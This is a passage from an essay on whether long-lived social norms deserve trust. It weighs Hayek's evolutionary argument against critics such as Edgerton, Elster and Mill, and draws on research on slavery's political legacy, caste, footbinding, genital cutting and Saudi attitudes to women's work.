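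Whitman accepts that Hayek's case for gradual reform is limited, because reaching a better set of rules may take a large change. Evolutionary arguments alone cannot show that people should never attempt one. However, Hayek could still argue that people who have known only one set of rules are usually poor judges of a very different set.

### Edgerton's sick societies

The American anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected examples of harmful customs in *Sick Societies* (1992) to argue against colleagues who assumed that any long-lived custom must be useful. In a later chapter, *Traditional Beliefs and Practices*, he discussed a classic account of the Navaho by Clyde Kluckhohn and Dorothea Leighton. They knew that the Navaho belief in witches caused fear and violence and sometimes made innocent people suffer, but argued that it held society together by letting people direct at witches the hostility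 they felt towards relatives. Edgerton objected that they never asked why the Navaho needed witches for this when other peoples had managed it with less suffering.

*Robert Edgerton's 'Sick Societies' (1992) Revisited* (Bertonneau 2009), a sympathetic and politically partisan essay, retells some of the book's other cases. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia at least ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, they found about 4,000 people with very simple tools. According to Edgerton, the men left most of the work of getting food, including dangerous tasks, to the women and denied them the best food. If he was right, these customs may have been extremely old, but the Tasmanians had competed only with one another, so no outside group had tested the customs they all shared.

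The Aztecs had many rivals and beat most of them. Anyone who judged customs by a group's success in 1500 would have had to conclude that Aztec raids for slaves and sacrificial victims worked. About twenty years later, neighbours who were tired of those raids helped a small Spanish force destroy the empire. Smallpox also contributed to the defeat, so the empire's fall is not clear evidence against its customs, and its rise was not clear evidence for them either.

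Edgerton thought customs usually last because they work just well enough that nobody sees an obvious need to change them. People also overlook some dangers. He cites the Lele of Zaire, who worried about bronchitis, infertility and lightning but largely ignored tuberculosis, which was much more common than lightning strikes. People who don't notice a harm, or don't connect it with a custom, won't drop the custom because of it.

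Edgerton's critics found two main faults. The anthropologist David Kertzer complained that many of the examples were not typical of small societies. Even a long list of bad old customs cannot show what proportion of old customs are bad. Edgerton admitted that nobody knew the proportion, since few anthropologists had considered that the customs they described might do harm. A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (2010) found circular reasoning in the part of the book about how societies collapse. The reasoning would be circular if the book treated a society's collapse as evidence that its customs were bad, then used those customs to explain the collapse. The Tasmanians suffered a catastrophe in the nineteenth century mainly because of British settlers and the diseases they brought, and better customs might not have saved them.

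Edgerton's cases refute the view, which many anthropologists held, that every lasting custom is useful, but not the weaker view that lasting customs are useful more often than new ones.

### Elster's missing link

Kluckhohn and Leighton explained a custom by its function, meaning a benefit it brings. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argued in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) that social scientists offer such explanations far too readily. He held that to explain a practice by its function for a group, they must show that the practice has an effect that benefits the group, that the people who follow the practice did not intend this effect, and that the group does not recognise that the practice causes it. They must also show that the effect sustains the practice through a causal chain that passes through the group.

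Social scientists often leave out this last condition, which Elster called a feedback loop. Suppose the spring closure does protect the fish. To meet Elster's condition, someone would have to show how the extra fish help keep the closure in place. Perhaps villages without a closure starve and their people move away. If the villagers would have kept the closure just as faithfully with no fish in the bay, its real benefit does not explain why it lasted.

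Steele shows how easily people can find functions if they don't have to identify the feedback that sustains the thing they are explaining. Almost anything benefits someone. For example, people have always fallen from heights and broken their necks, and one could argue that these falls serve to favour people with strong bones and good judgement. He also cites the anthropologist C. R. Hallpike's joke that dry rot exists to make people redecorate their houses.

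Elster's demand is closely related to the calculation about the thousand-year-old norm. The goodness of some norms can explain why they outlast bad ones only if there is a feedback loop through which being good helps to keep them going. Without one, any difference in how long good and bad norms last is a coincidence.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanations in Marx, replied that people can have good evidence for such an explanation before they know the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Cohen was right, and his reply suggests a way to test a custom, though it requires comparing more than one community. If villages along a coast close their fisheries whenever the local fish spawn, some in spring and others in autumn, then spawning probably helps explain the closures, even if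 nobody knows how.

### Is a growing population a sign of good rules?

Hayek's feedback mechanism for norms is population growth. In *The Fatal Conceit*, he argued that groups whose rules let them grow fastest would replace or absorb the others, and that market rules best enabled this growth.

*The Evolution of the Market* questions how a fast-growing group would replace a slow-growing one. The faster-growing group might win a war, but a badly run planned economy can still have an efficient army. It might take over land that others need, as farmers do when they fence off their neighbours' hunting grounds. But if the neighbours depend on hiring migrant workers, the first group's growth gives them cheaper labour and lets them grow too. The essay suggests that rules often spread because they suit the people who adopt them, whatever happens to the population. For example, villagers who start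 selling fish to outsiders get rich and others copy them, even if the extra fishing eventually wipes out the fish.

Whitman notes that when Europe industrialised, women began to have fewer children, and the habit spread even though it slowed population growth. He concludes that a custom has to appeal to people before its effect on their numbers can matter, and an appealing custom may not help them survive.

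Most rich market societies now have too few births to replace their populations without immigration, which counts against them by Hayek's own measure. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues that market morality is too weak by itself to hold a successful group together, and that Hayek underestimated the tribal loyalties he wanted people to outgrow. A defender could reasonably answer that market societies attract migrants, which Hayek also counted as success, but this changes the measure from birth rates to where people want to live.

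Attracting migrants is a better measure of a norm's value than population growth, because people usually move in the hope of a better life. A village where girls marry at fourteen and spend their lives bearing children may well outgrow its neighbours, but few people would call this a good norm, and the girls might leave if they could. Migration is still an imperfect guide, since people may move to a rich country for its wages while disliking many of its customs.

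### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume pointed out that writers on morality often move from what is the case to what people ought to do without explaining the step. Critics have accused Hayek of doing this. In a passage that Whitman quotes, Hayek answered that he did not claim the results of group selection were necessarily good, any more than he thought cockroaches had moral value because they had lasted so long.

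Hayek's factual premise for keeping the market is that the world can feed its present population only because people follow the market's rules. His moral premise, which almost everyone accepts, is that it would be wrong to let a large part of humanity die. It follows that people should not abolish those rules. The argument is valid, so Hayek escapes Hume's objection that facts alone cannot establish what people ought to do.

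But this reply barely relies on the history of selection. Economists have to establish its factual premise by showing how markets coordinate production and why the alternatives would fail. The argument would be just as good if someone had invented the market last year. It also supports only the rules that people need to stay alive. It does not obviously support a particular law of inheritance, and a duty to feed the people who already exist does not imply that a larger population would be better.

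Hayek also believed that moral beliefs evolved. *The Evolution of the Market* suggests that if people think it wrong to let others starve only because groups with that belief did well, there may be no firm ground for calling anything good. This worry is serious, but it applies to everyone's morality, not just Hayek's. The fact that a belief evolved shows neither that it is true nor that it is false.

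### What defenders can still claim

Objections to the idea that whatever lasts is best do not apply to Hayek, as Whitman's defence of him makes clear. Hayek wrote that some rules of judge-made law might be very bad, and that the institutions of property were "hardly perfect". The objections do apply to some who cite him, and a defender who gives up that idea has to say how much of the argument from survival remains.

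One answer is that survival creates only a presumption that a norm is good. In the earlier calculation, a norm that has lasted a thousand years has a 63 percent chance of being good, which is a reason to look carefully before dropping it. The presumption can be much stronger if unconnected societies have kept the same norm. If five such societies each kept it for a thousand years under the same test, the chance that it is good rises to about 94 percent.

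A norm's survival in five societies counts as five tests only if the tests are independent, and people everywhere have much the same minds. Edgerton thinks it very likely that belief in some kinds of magic is universal because human minds evolved to think that way. A naturally appealing idea may last in all five societies for the same bad reason. Agreement across cultures is better evidence for a norm that people find hard to follow, such as repaying a debt to a stranger, than for one that comes easily, such as taking revenge. Even then, one has to rule out that a few powerful people imposed the norm in each place.

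Defenders can also reply, often correctly, that untried alternatives have even less evidence behind them. A reformer who points out that an old rule has only a 63 percent chance of being good still has to show that the replacement would do better, and people tend to be too optimistic about their own plans. But many proposed reforms have already been tried elsewhere. A village considering a shorter closure may be able to visit three others that have already shortened theirs.

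People can also judge some new rules quickly. Among the Sebei of Uganda, a prophet named Matui introduced a ritual in which all the men of a parish gathered and swore not to commit certain acts. Edgerton thinks it probably did the Sebei good, because it reduced violence between clans. The ritual was new, but the Sebei could soon see whether the clans were still fighting.

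## Do inherited norms serve the powerful?

A norm can also last because it is valuable to a few people who can keep it in place. Suppose the fishing village has another old custom, which gives the chief's family a fifth of every catch. For three hundred years the family has appointed the watchmen, judged disputes and taught children that the sea god wants the chief to have his share. The family dropped the parts of the custom that provoked revolt and held on to the parts that kept people quiet. The custom has been through a long test and probably does hold knowledge about how to rule a fishing village.

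People who raise this objection can accept that norms are tested, but they deny that the test favours what is good for everyone who has to live by them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all new norms suit the rulers, and that each of these has a 97 percent chance of lasting a century, whether it is good or bad for everyone else. The other half go against the rulers' interests. Half of these are good for everyone else and have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, while the rest are bad and have an 80 percent chance. After ten centuries, about three-quarters of the surviving norms suit the rulers, and their age is no evidence that they are good for anyone else. But a norm that has lasted that long against the rulers' interests has a 76 percent chance of being good for everyone else.

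### Mill's tampered judge

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill applied the objection to inequality between the sexes, the oldest and most widespread inequality he knew. In England at the time, a wife's earnings belonged to her husband and no woman could vote for Parliament. Mill offered to accept custom and general feeling as conclusive against him unless he could show that this judge had been "tampered with".

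John Stuart Mill accepted that a widespread practice is sometimes good evidence. If societies had tried the rule of women over men, equality, and various mixtures, and had all settled on the rule of men, that would be some reason to think it was the best arrangement at the time. But nobody had made the comparison. "Experience cannot possibly have decided between two courses", he wrote, when people have lived under only one. People had survived and even prospered under the rule of men, but that could not establish whether they would have prospered more without it.

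Mill thought the subjection of women began because men were strong enough to force women to obey, and lawmakers then turned that power into a legal right. This is as conjectural as Hayek's history of trade, and Mill exaggerated when he said that no alternative had ever been tried. Among the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, of north-eastern America, senior women chose the chiefs and could remove them. A follower of Hayek might answer that such societies lost out to European ones, but the Europeans had guns, far greater numbers and more resistance to smallpox, so their victory is little evidence about the best way to treat women. Since Mill's death, many countries have given women the vote, their own property and entry to the professions. These include most of the world's richest countries, which at least refutes the fear that a society could not function that way.

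Mill accepted some evidence from history. He thought people had learned over a thousand years to let individuals choose their own work, because governments had tried guild monopolies, compulsory apprenticeships and almost every other kind of control, with bad results. He trusted this lesson because it came from comparing alternatives.

### Whose ideas are they?

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argued in *The German Ideology*, written in 1845–46, that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas", because the people who control land and factories also control most of what others print and teach. In their account, a class that wants power has to present its own interest as everyone's. Nobles therefore praised honour and loyalty, and the merchants and manufacturers who displaced them praised freedom and equality. Later writers called such ideas ideology, meaning beliefs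 that make one group's power look natural or good for all.

If Marx and Engels were right that the ruling class controls which ideas spread, Burke should not have trusted a prejudice more because many people shared it. They may share it only because the powerful paid their teachers. However, an idea that serves the powerful can still be true. For example, a factory owner benefits when workers correctly believe that drinking on the job is dangerous.

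In *The Reactionary Mind* (2011), the American political theorist Corey Robin argued that conservatives since Burke have mainly defended hierarchy against movements from below, especially the private power of husbands and employers. He said they did so on the principle that "some are fit, and thus ought, to rule others". Robin pointed out that Burke and the French monarchist Joseph de Maistre both criticised the old order as decadent, which would be surprising if they simply loved what was old.

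The historian Mark Lilla replied that it is a tautology to say conservatives react against the left if they are defined as people who do. Alex Gourevitch, a more sympathetic reviewer, asked whether conservatives want hierarchy or merely accept it as a result of other things they value. Burke's attacks on British rule in India are also hard to reconcile with Robin's account. A person's motive for making an argument does not show that the argument is wrong. Inherited institutions could have held knowledge even if Burke defended them because he favored the aristocracy. Robin's account is more useful as a reason to check which customs a conservative defends. Someone who praises the tested wisdom of employers' customs but not of trade unions' customs probably has a reason other than the customs' age.

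### How a bad norm keeps its place

Powerful people can write a norm into law and share the work of enforcing it. Mill observed that a master no longer had to hold his slaves by his own strength once the other masters had bound themselves to help. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 extended this obligation to states without slavery, whose citizens could be ordered to help capture people who had escaped.

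The people harmed by a norm may have no part in judging it. Suppose a custom gives each of a village's fifty men two extra fish a week and takes five from each of its fifty women. The village is 150 fish a week worse off. If only the men's opinions count, all fifty may agree that the custom works, but they are judging whether it works for men. By Condorcet's theorem, their agreement can still look like overwhelming evidence that it works for the whole village.

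Hayek thought that successful groups attract outsiders, but people's choices to join or stay are evidence of a norm's value only if they are free to leave. A Russian law code of 1649 tied peasants to their landlords' estates, so their staying was not evidence that they liked it there. Before 1857, an Englishwoman needed a private Act of Parliament to get a full divorce, and only four women ever obtained one.

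People can also come to want what their position allows. Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Mill believed that men had deliberately encouraged women to adapt in this way. He wrote that other masters were content with obedience, but men also wanted affection, so they used "the whole force of education" to teach girls that submission was their nature. Amartya Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or middling, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal.

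People may also keep quiet because complaining is risky. Mill noted that a wife who took a violent husband to court then had to go home with him. The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott, who lived in a Malaysian rice village in the late 1970s, found that poor villagers were polite to rich ones in public but scathing about them in private. So a visitor who sees people following a norm without complaint cannot easily tell whether they approve of it, have learned not to want anything else, or are afraid.

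### What cotton left behind

Some of the best evidence on power and long-lasting norms comes from places where an institution ended, because researchers can look for what outlived it. In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) asked whether white Southerners' attitudes still depend on how common slavery was in their county in 1860. Enslaved people made up 68 percent of the population in Greenwood, Mississippi, but only 15 percent in Asheville, North Carolina, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard researchers discuss Southern politics' roots in slavery*.

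The researchers used surveys of more than 40,000 white Southerners from 2006 to 2011 and adjusted for county conditions in 1860, including wealth, farm sizes and railways. Where the share of people in slavery had been 20 percentage points higher, the share of whites who called themselves Democrats was 2.3 percentage points lower, and the share who supported affirmative action was about 3 points lower. In an older survey that asked people to rate groups from 0 to 100, whites in such places favored whites over Black people by 7 more points. A gap in the share enslaved as wide as the one between Greenwood and Asheville would correspond to a difference of about 7 points in Democratic identification and 8 in support for affirmative action. These effects are modest, and people choose a party or oppose a policy for many reasons. The 0-to-100 ratings measure racial feeling more directly, but they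 came from only about fifty counties.

Counties with many slaves may have differed from other counties in ways that nobody recorded. Acharya and his colleagues therefore made a second estimate using only the differences in slavery that soil and climate could predict, since people's attitudes don't determine whether land suits cotton. The estimated effects roughly doubled. This method fails if good cotton land affects attitudes in some other way, for instance by keeping a county rural. But outside the South, such land had either little association with whites' attitudes or the opposite association.

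Former slave counties also tend to have many Black residents today, and whites might be reacting to that. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers accounted for this. Whites who moved into or out of former slave counties between 1935 and 1940 were also similar to other movers in age, education and wages. The comparison of movers is weaker evidence, because it covers only five years and does not include their opinions.

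Acharya and colleagues think that the attitudes lasted because they were useful to landowners. After emancipation, cotton planters still needed cheap labor, but their workers could now leave, and in some places Black voters outnumbered white ones. Planters used vagrancy laws and Ku Klux Klan terror to keep workers in the fields, and encouraged hostility toward Black people among poorer whites. For each additional 10 percentage points of its population enslaved in 1860, a county had about 1.8 more lynchings of Black people per 100,000 residents between 1882 and 1930.

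The researchers used the spread of tractors in the 1930s to test this explanation. In counties where tractors did not spread, a 10-point higher share of enslaved people in the population went with a 1.8-point lower share of Democrats among whites today. Where tractors spread fast, the difference was only 0.2 points. This is close to the feedback loop that Elster demanded, except that the landowners were the ones who benefited from the racial norms. Slavery's effect on white attitudes is weaker where they stopped needing so many workers. But the landowners' interest cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect was just as strong among whites born after 1965. Parents probably passed the attitudes on. In a survey that followed 241 Southern students from 1965 to 1997, those whose parents had been more hostile to Black people still tended to be more hostile themselves.

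Bateman and Schickler (2023), in *Deeper Roots*, dispute the timing. They found that in Virginia, long before the Civil War, legislators from places with more slavery were more likely to vote to restrict free Black people's right to learn to read and write. If so, the planters' reaction to emancipation cannot explain the whole pattern. In a summary for the blog Broadstreet, they accept that slavery shaped where white hostility is strongest, and say their findings support the idea that racism grew most where people most needed to justify forced labour. Whichever date is right, a defender of custom would be badly mistaken to treat the age of these attitudes in cotton counties as evidence of their wisdom.

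### Taking the norms elsewhere

Racial norms also travelled with people who had held power. In *The Confederate Diaspora*, Bazzi, Ferrara and colleagues (2026) traced about half a million white people who left the former Confederate states in the thirty years after the Civil War, including more than 100,000 former slaveholders and members of their families. By 1900 these migrants averaged only 2.2 percent of the population in the counties where they settled. Yet each extra percentage point in their share of a county's population raised the chance of Klan activity there by 3.5 percentage points, the chance of a lynching by 1.7 points, and the chance that the county had no Black residents left by 2.4 points.

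The effects remained when Bazzi and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the migrants had chosen places where people already agreed with them. They did this by predicting how many migrants would arrive in each county from where earlier Southerners had settled by 1870. The migrants, especially the former slaveholders, were unusually likely to become judges, lawmen, clergymen, teachers and newspapermen. They had more influence in thinly settled counties, where institutions were still taking shape.

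Hayek expected norms to spread when people moved and copied one another, and both happened when Southerners migrated. White men in Denver who lived next door to Southern families were more likely than others to join the Klan in the 1920s. But the migrants came from a region that had just lost a war and much of its wealth, so their neighbours had little reason to see them as a more successful group worth copying. A better explanation is that the migrants held offices that let them enforce and teach norms.

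When the law stops enforcing a norm, people with money may build private institutions that enforce it. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954, white Southerners founded hundreds of all-white private schools. In *How Backlash in Schools Shaped the Political Evolution of People and Places*, Williamson and Holcomb (2025) matched more than 500 South Carolina school yearbooks to voter records. White men who had grown up near one of these private schools were more likely to register as Republicans. In national surveys, exposure to such a school was associated with more racist attitudes but not with more conservative views on racial policy. The survey evidence is only suggestive because it covers people who never left the county where they grew up.

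### Ten minutes' work for ten days' pay

India's castes are ranked hereditary groups, many of which have a traditional occupation. For *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, Oh (2020) offered 630 male labourers in rural Odisha a few hours' work making paper bags, with a short extra task to do in private. Some extra tasks, such as washing clothes, are traditionally the work of one caste, while others, such as washing farm tools, are not. The pay was the same whatever the extra task.

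Men were 23 percentage points less likely to accept work if the task belonged to a higher caste than their own, and 47 points less likely if it belonged to a lower one. Even ten minutes of such work put them off, and it made no difference whether other people would learn of their choice. In a second experiment with 106 workers, 43 percent refused to spend ten minutes on another caste's task for ten times their daily wage, 29 points more than refused a similar task with no link to caste.

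A man who turns down lower-caste work may be protecting his own rank, but that motive makes it harder to explain why he would also turn down higher-caste work, in private and at a cost to himself. He may have learned to accept his rank, as Mill would have said, or he may be proud of his own caste's trade. Oh measured how strongly the men held to the norm, not how they came to hold it. Their loyalty would look much the same whether or not the caste system was good for them.

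People at the bottom may also find it harder to resist together. Hoff, Kshetramade and Fehr (2009), in *Caste and Punishment*, found that low-caste people were much less willing than high-caste people to punish someone who had wronged a member of their own caste, even after allowing for wealth, education and political activity. Such a group may seldom object to a norm even when it has the legal right to do so.

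### Norms that bind rulers

Defenders of tradition can reply that many old norms restrain the powerful. The Marxist historian E. P. Thompson came to this view in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), after studying an act of 1723 that made many kinds of poaching punishable by death. He thought that the English gentry used the law to protect their own interests, but that the law could make their power look just only if the courts sometimes were just, so the gentry sometimes lost. He called the rule of law "an unqualified human good".

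This is a good reply, and the numbers at the start of this section support it, because a norm that has lasted against the rulers' interests has passed a harder test. But Mill's history suggests a limit. He wrote that the Church told nobles for more than a thousand years to stop fighting one another and oppressing their serfs, with hardly any success. They stopped when kings, walled towns and disciplined infantry became strong enough to make them. Magna Carta, which rebellious barons forced on King John in 1215, made its best-known promises to free men, but a large share of English peasants were unfree. A norm that binds a ruler is probably good for the people strong enough to impose it, and perhaps for nobody else.

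A ruler's interests can also overlap with his subjects'. A chief who takes a fifth of every catch wants the fish to last, so he has good reason to enforce a fishing closure that protects them. But his share depends on the total catch, so two hundred hungry fishers bring him as much as a hundred well-fed ones who land the same amount.

Burke's followers add that revolutions transfer power without removing it. Milovan Djilas, one of communist Yugoslavia's former leaders, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that party officials had become a new class of owners. The American South also offers some support for this reply, since many planters kept their land after the Civil War and regained political control. But emancipation freed four million people, so the change was far from futile. The reply is advice about how to reform, because new rulers will also make norms to suit themselves, and nobody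 will have had time to find ways around them. It does not show that the old rulers' norms hold knowledge useful to the people who obey them.

### When a norm's age counts for more

Mill thought people first lived by something other than force in the ancient republics, which men "not very unequal in strength" had founded by agreement. When power is spread this way, no small group can preserve a norm solely for its own benefit. A norm's age is also better evidence in its favor if the people it burdened could object or leave, and if people had tried an alternative.

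Few old norms meet this standard as well as the grazing rules of Törbel, a Swiss mountain village that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Since 1517 no villager has been allowed to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. The cattle owners elected the officials who ran the pasture, and each owner could see whether the rule was ruining the grass. They also owned private fields and gardens, so they knew from experience how private and shared land compared. It is reasonable to think the rule has lasted because it works for them. Its age is weaker evidence that it suited outsiders, whom a village document of 1483 barred from the pasture even if they bought land in Törbel, or the village's women, who had little formal say in Swiss local government until about 1970.

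A norm that falls short of this standard isn't necessarily bad. Masters wanted their slaves to be honest, and honesty is still a good norm, but how long it lasted under slavery doesn't show that. Better evidence would be how people behaved where the masters had no say, such as whether slaves kept their promises to one another.

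## Can a norm last only because everyone expects it?

The fishing village may keep its spring closure only because everyone expects everyone else to keep it. Economists call such a rule a convention. *The Economics of Convention* (Young 1996) describes one as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Each person has good reason to conform as long as the others do. Leibo and colleagues define a convention more loosely, as behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. On either definition, a convention can last without being a good rule.

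### A market in the wrong place

Suppose fishers and farmers meet every week to trade. Their custom is to meet on the beach (rule A), although an inland crossroads (rule B) would save most of them a long walk. Two people gain 2 each if they both go to the beach, 3 each if they both go to the crossroads, and nothing if they go to different places.

When everyone goes to the beach, a farmer who tries the crossroads meets nobody and gains 0 instead of 2. If a share *q* of the others go to the crossroads, the farmer can expect to gain 3*q* there and 2(1 − *q*) on the beach. These gains are equal when *q* is 0.4. When *q* is lower, people at the crossroads do worse and drift back to the beach, and when it is higher, people on the beach do worse and move to the crossroads.

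The beach market could therefore last for centuries after everyone had realised that the crossroads was better. It would need no hidden merit, no ruler to enforce it, and no fines like those that kept villagers burning fish for the sea god.

Driving on one side of the road works the same way. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, reports that a religious party in Pakistan, where people drive on the left, once told the pious to drive on the right. It withdrew the order within two weeks, after several serious accidents. Sweden switched from left to right in 1967 because its neighbours drove on the right and visitors kept causing crashes. Swedes could not have switched one at a time, even if they had all wanted to.

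### Which rule does chance favour?

A population can also leave a convention by accident. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) presents a model in which people look at a sample of what others have done recently and choose the best reply to it. Occasionally someone makes a mistake or tries something new. Usually this has no lasting effect, but once in a long while enough people deviate at about the same time to push the population past its tipping point. Conventions therefore stay stable for long periods and then change suddenly.

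A simplified version shows which rule lasts longer. Suppose there are ten traders, and each has a 5 percent chance every week of going to the wrong place. The market moves from the beach to the crossroads if at least five of them go to the crossroads in the same week, which happens about once in 300 years. To move it back, at least seven would have to go to the beach in the same week, which happens about once in 230,000 years. Over a long enough period, the traders would spend more than 99 percent of their time at the crossroads, the better place.

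This should encourage a defender of custom, because it means better rules can outlast worse ones without competition between groups. But the change can take a very long time. With a hundred traders instead of ten, the market would probably take longer than the age of the universe to leave the beach. Change comes faster if people deal mainly with their neighbours, since a small cluster can switch first and the new rule can spread from there. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) acknowledges that the theory focuses on the very long run and explains much less about shorter periods.

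Chance also doesn't always lead to the better rule. Suppose that anyone on the beach can sell to passing ships, and so gains 2 whether or not a trading partner turns up. The crossroads still gives 3, but only to people who find a partner there. A trader then does better at the crossroads only if more than two-thirds of the others go there. This makes the beach harder to leave than the crossroads, and in the long run the traders will spend most of their time there, although they would all be better off at the crossroads.

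Economists call the rule that wins in such two-way choices risk-dominant. It is the better choice for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to follow either rule. A long-lived convention may therefore be safe to follow when other people are unpredictable without being good for the group.

### Half the harvest

Some conventions contain a little knowledge. Young and the economist Mary Burke studied contracts on several thousand farms in Illinois, where landowners and tenants often split the harvest. More than 98 percent of these contracts gave the tenant a half, three-fifths or two-thirds. In Tazewell County, in the north of the state, the tenant's share was almost always a half, even though the best farms were nearly twice as productive as the worst. In Effingham County, in the south, the tenant's share was most often two-thirds.

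Southern land is generally poorer, so a tenant there needs a larger share to make a living. The custom therefore fits the average soil of each region. But it fits individual farms badly, and tenants on good land earned more without apparently working harder or better. A newcomer could learn something about a region's soil from its customary share, but very little about a particular field.

People sometimes claim a longer history for a convention than it has. Young mentions Alfred Winslow Jones, who started the first hedge fund in the 1940s and took 20 percent of the profits. Jones defended the figure by saying that Phoenician merchants had charged the same. Twenty percent remained the industry's standard rate for decades, whatever the size of the fund.

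### The QWERTY keyboard

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the standard QWERTY keyboard was a case of path dependence, in which accidents of history keep a worse option in place. Manufacturers adopted the layout in the 1870s. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments that suggested retraining typists on it would pay for itself within days.

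Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. The Navy had compared groups of typists who were not alike and measured their progress in different ways. A later government study by Earle Strong was more careful. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong's typists needed 100 hours of training on Dvorak to get back to their old speed. He then gave them and equally good QWERTY typists further training, and found no advantage for Dvorak.

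Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about keyboards. But the traders' example shows that people can get stuck with a worse rule, so the broader dispute is about how often this happens and how much harm it does. One reason to expect it to be rare in business is that somebody can usually profit from ending it. If the Dvorak layout had made typists much faster, a large firm could have retrained its staff and kept the gains, whatever other firms did.

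This reason applies less well to social norms. A family that gives up a harmful marriage custom cannot charge other families for making the change easier, and it may be unable to give up the custom unless they do too. The keyboard case is therefore weak evidence that harmful lock-in is rare among norms.

### How families stopped binding feet

For centuries most Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. Starting when a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her smaller toes under her feet and held them there with tight bandages, until her feet were about four inches long and she could hardly walk. Mackie cites an estimate that one girl in ten died from the treatment. The custom probably began at the imperial court, where he thinks it helped powerful men keep control of their many wives and concubines. Lower-ranking families copied it so their daughters could marry into higher ranks.

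By the nineteenth century, most families who bound their daughters' feet had no connection with the court. Parents did it because they believed no respectable man would marry a woman with natural feet. Mackie compares these families to a theatre audience. The front row stands to see better, so everyone behind has to stand too. Long after the front row has gone home, the rest are still standing, because anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

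The Manchu emperors failed to stop footbinding with bans in 1665 and 1847. Missionaries founded the first society against it in 1874, and larger ones followed in the 1890s. Members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was essential, because it gave the daughters someone to marry.

A handful of families would still have had too few possible matches. But once enough had joined, members were better off than if they had kept binding, even while most of their neighbours still did. They also gained from every new recruit, so they had a reason to campaign. By explaining the harm of binding, they made other families more willing to stop, which lowered the number who had to join before everyone else would stop too. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of females with bound feet fell from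 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe girls by their year of birth, since older women's feet could not grow back to normal.

Such a rapid collapse fits a convention, but it may also have an economic explanation. The anthropologist Hill Gates found that almost none of the women in her surveys remembered hearing any campaign against footbinding. She argued that families bound girls' feet more often where girls could do useful work sitting down, such as spinning, and stopped when factory goods made that work worthless. Mackie answers that the campaigns may have reached villages indirectly and that both causes could have operated. If Gates is right, though, footbinding in the countryside lasted partly because it was useful to the household, even though it harmed the girl.

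### Genital cutting in Sudan

Mackie thought that parents who cut their daughters' genitals were in the same trap. In infibulation, the most severe form, a cutter removes tissue and closes the wound, leaving only a small opening. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60 percent of the women and 58 percent of the men wanted to abolish genital cutting, yet 66 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men planned to have their daughters cut. In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Senegal had come up with public pledges without having heard of his theory. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that led up to such pledges.

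Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested the theory behind these programmes. In their version, a marriage adds *b* to a family's welfare and cutting lowers it by *c*. Children marry successfully only if both families follow the same practice. A family is therefore better off cutting if more than (*b* + *c*)/2*b* of families do it. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the tipping point is 70 percent. Cutting should rise towards 100 percent in a community above that level and fall towards zero in one below it.

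The researchers collected data on about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may lie about cutting, so photographers took pictures of the girls' feet. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Doctors also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for it. In one community every girl had been cut. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that did not.

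A community might still contain two separate groups, one that cuts and one that doesn't, with children marrying only within their own group. Efferson and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring how quickly 2,260 adults associated pictures of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two groups with opposite norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed a single cluster. The researchers' model also predicted no stable mixture within a community, even when families could sort themselves into separate marriage pools.

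This is strong evidence against the simple version of Mackie's theory, at least in Gezira. Expectations may still matter, because some adults in every community said their family would refuse a marriage over cutting. Families may differ in how much they care about the practice itself, so some would stop if their neighbours did and others would carry on regardless. The University of Zurich warns that a public declaration may then attract only families already inclined to stop. But Efferson told Dewedar, a science journalist, that the study had not tested any programmes and could not show which worked best.

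A family's private reasons may also be mistaken in ways that experience cannot correct. Mackie reports that the Bambara of Mali believed contact with the clitoris during sex would kill a man. He calls this a belief trap, because nobody who holds the belief will risk testing it. Where every woman has been cut, people may not recognise the harm. Some Sudanese women told an interviewer that they urinated normally, but when she asked further, they said it took about fifteen minutes.

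### What Saudi husbands thought of one another

A norm can also last because people misjudge what others think. In Saudi Arabia, custom gave husbands much of the say over whether their wives took a job. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 percent said yes, but on average the men guessed that only about 63 percent of the others in the room would agree.

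The researchers then told half the men the true figure for their own session. Every man could choose between a small gift voucher and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who had heard the figure, 32 percent signed their wives up, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. A few months later, about 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6 percent of the other men's wives. About 6 percent and 1 percent, respectively, had been to an interview. The difference in how many had such jobs was too small to distinguish from chance.

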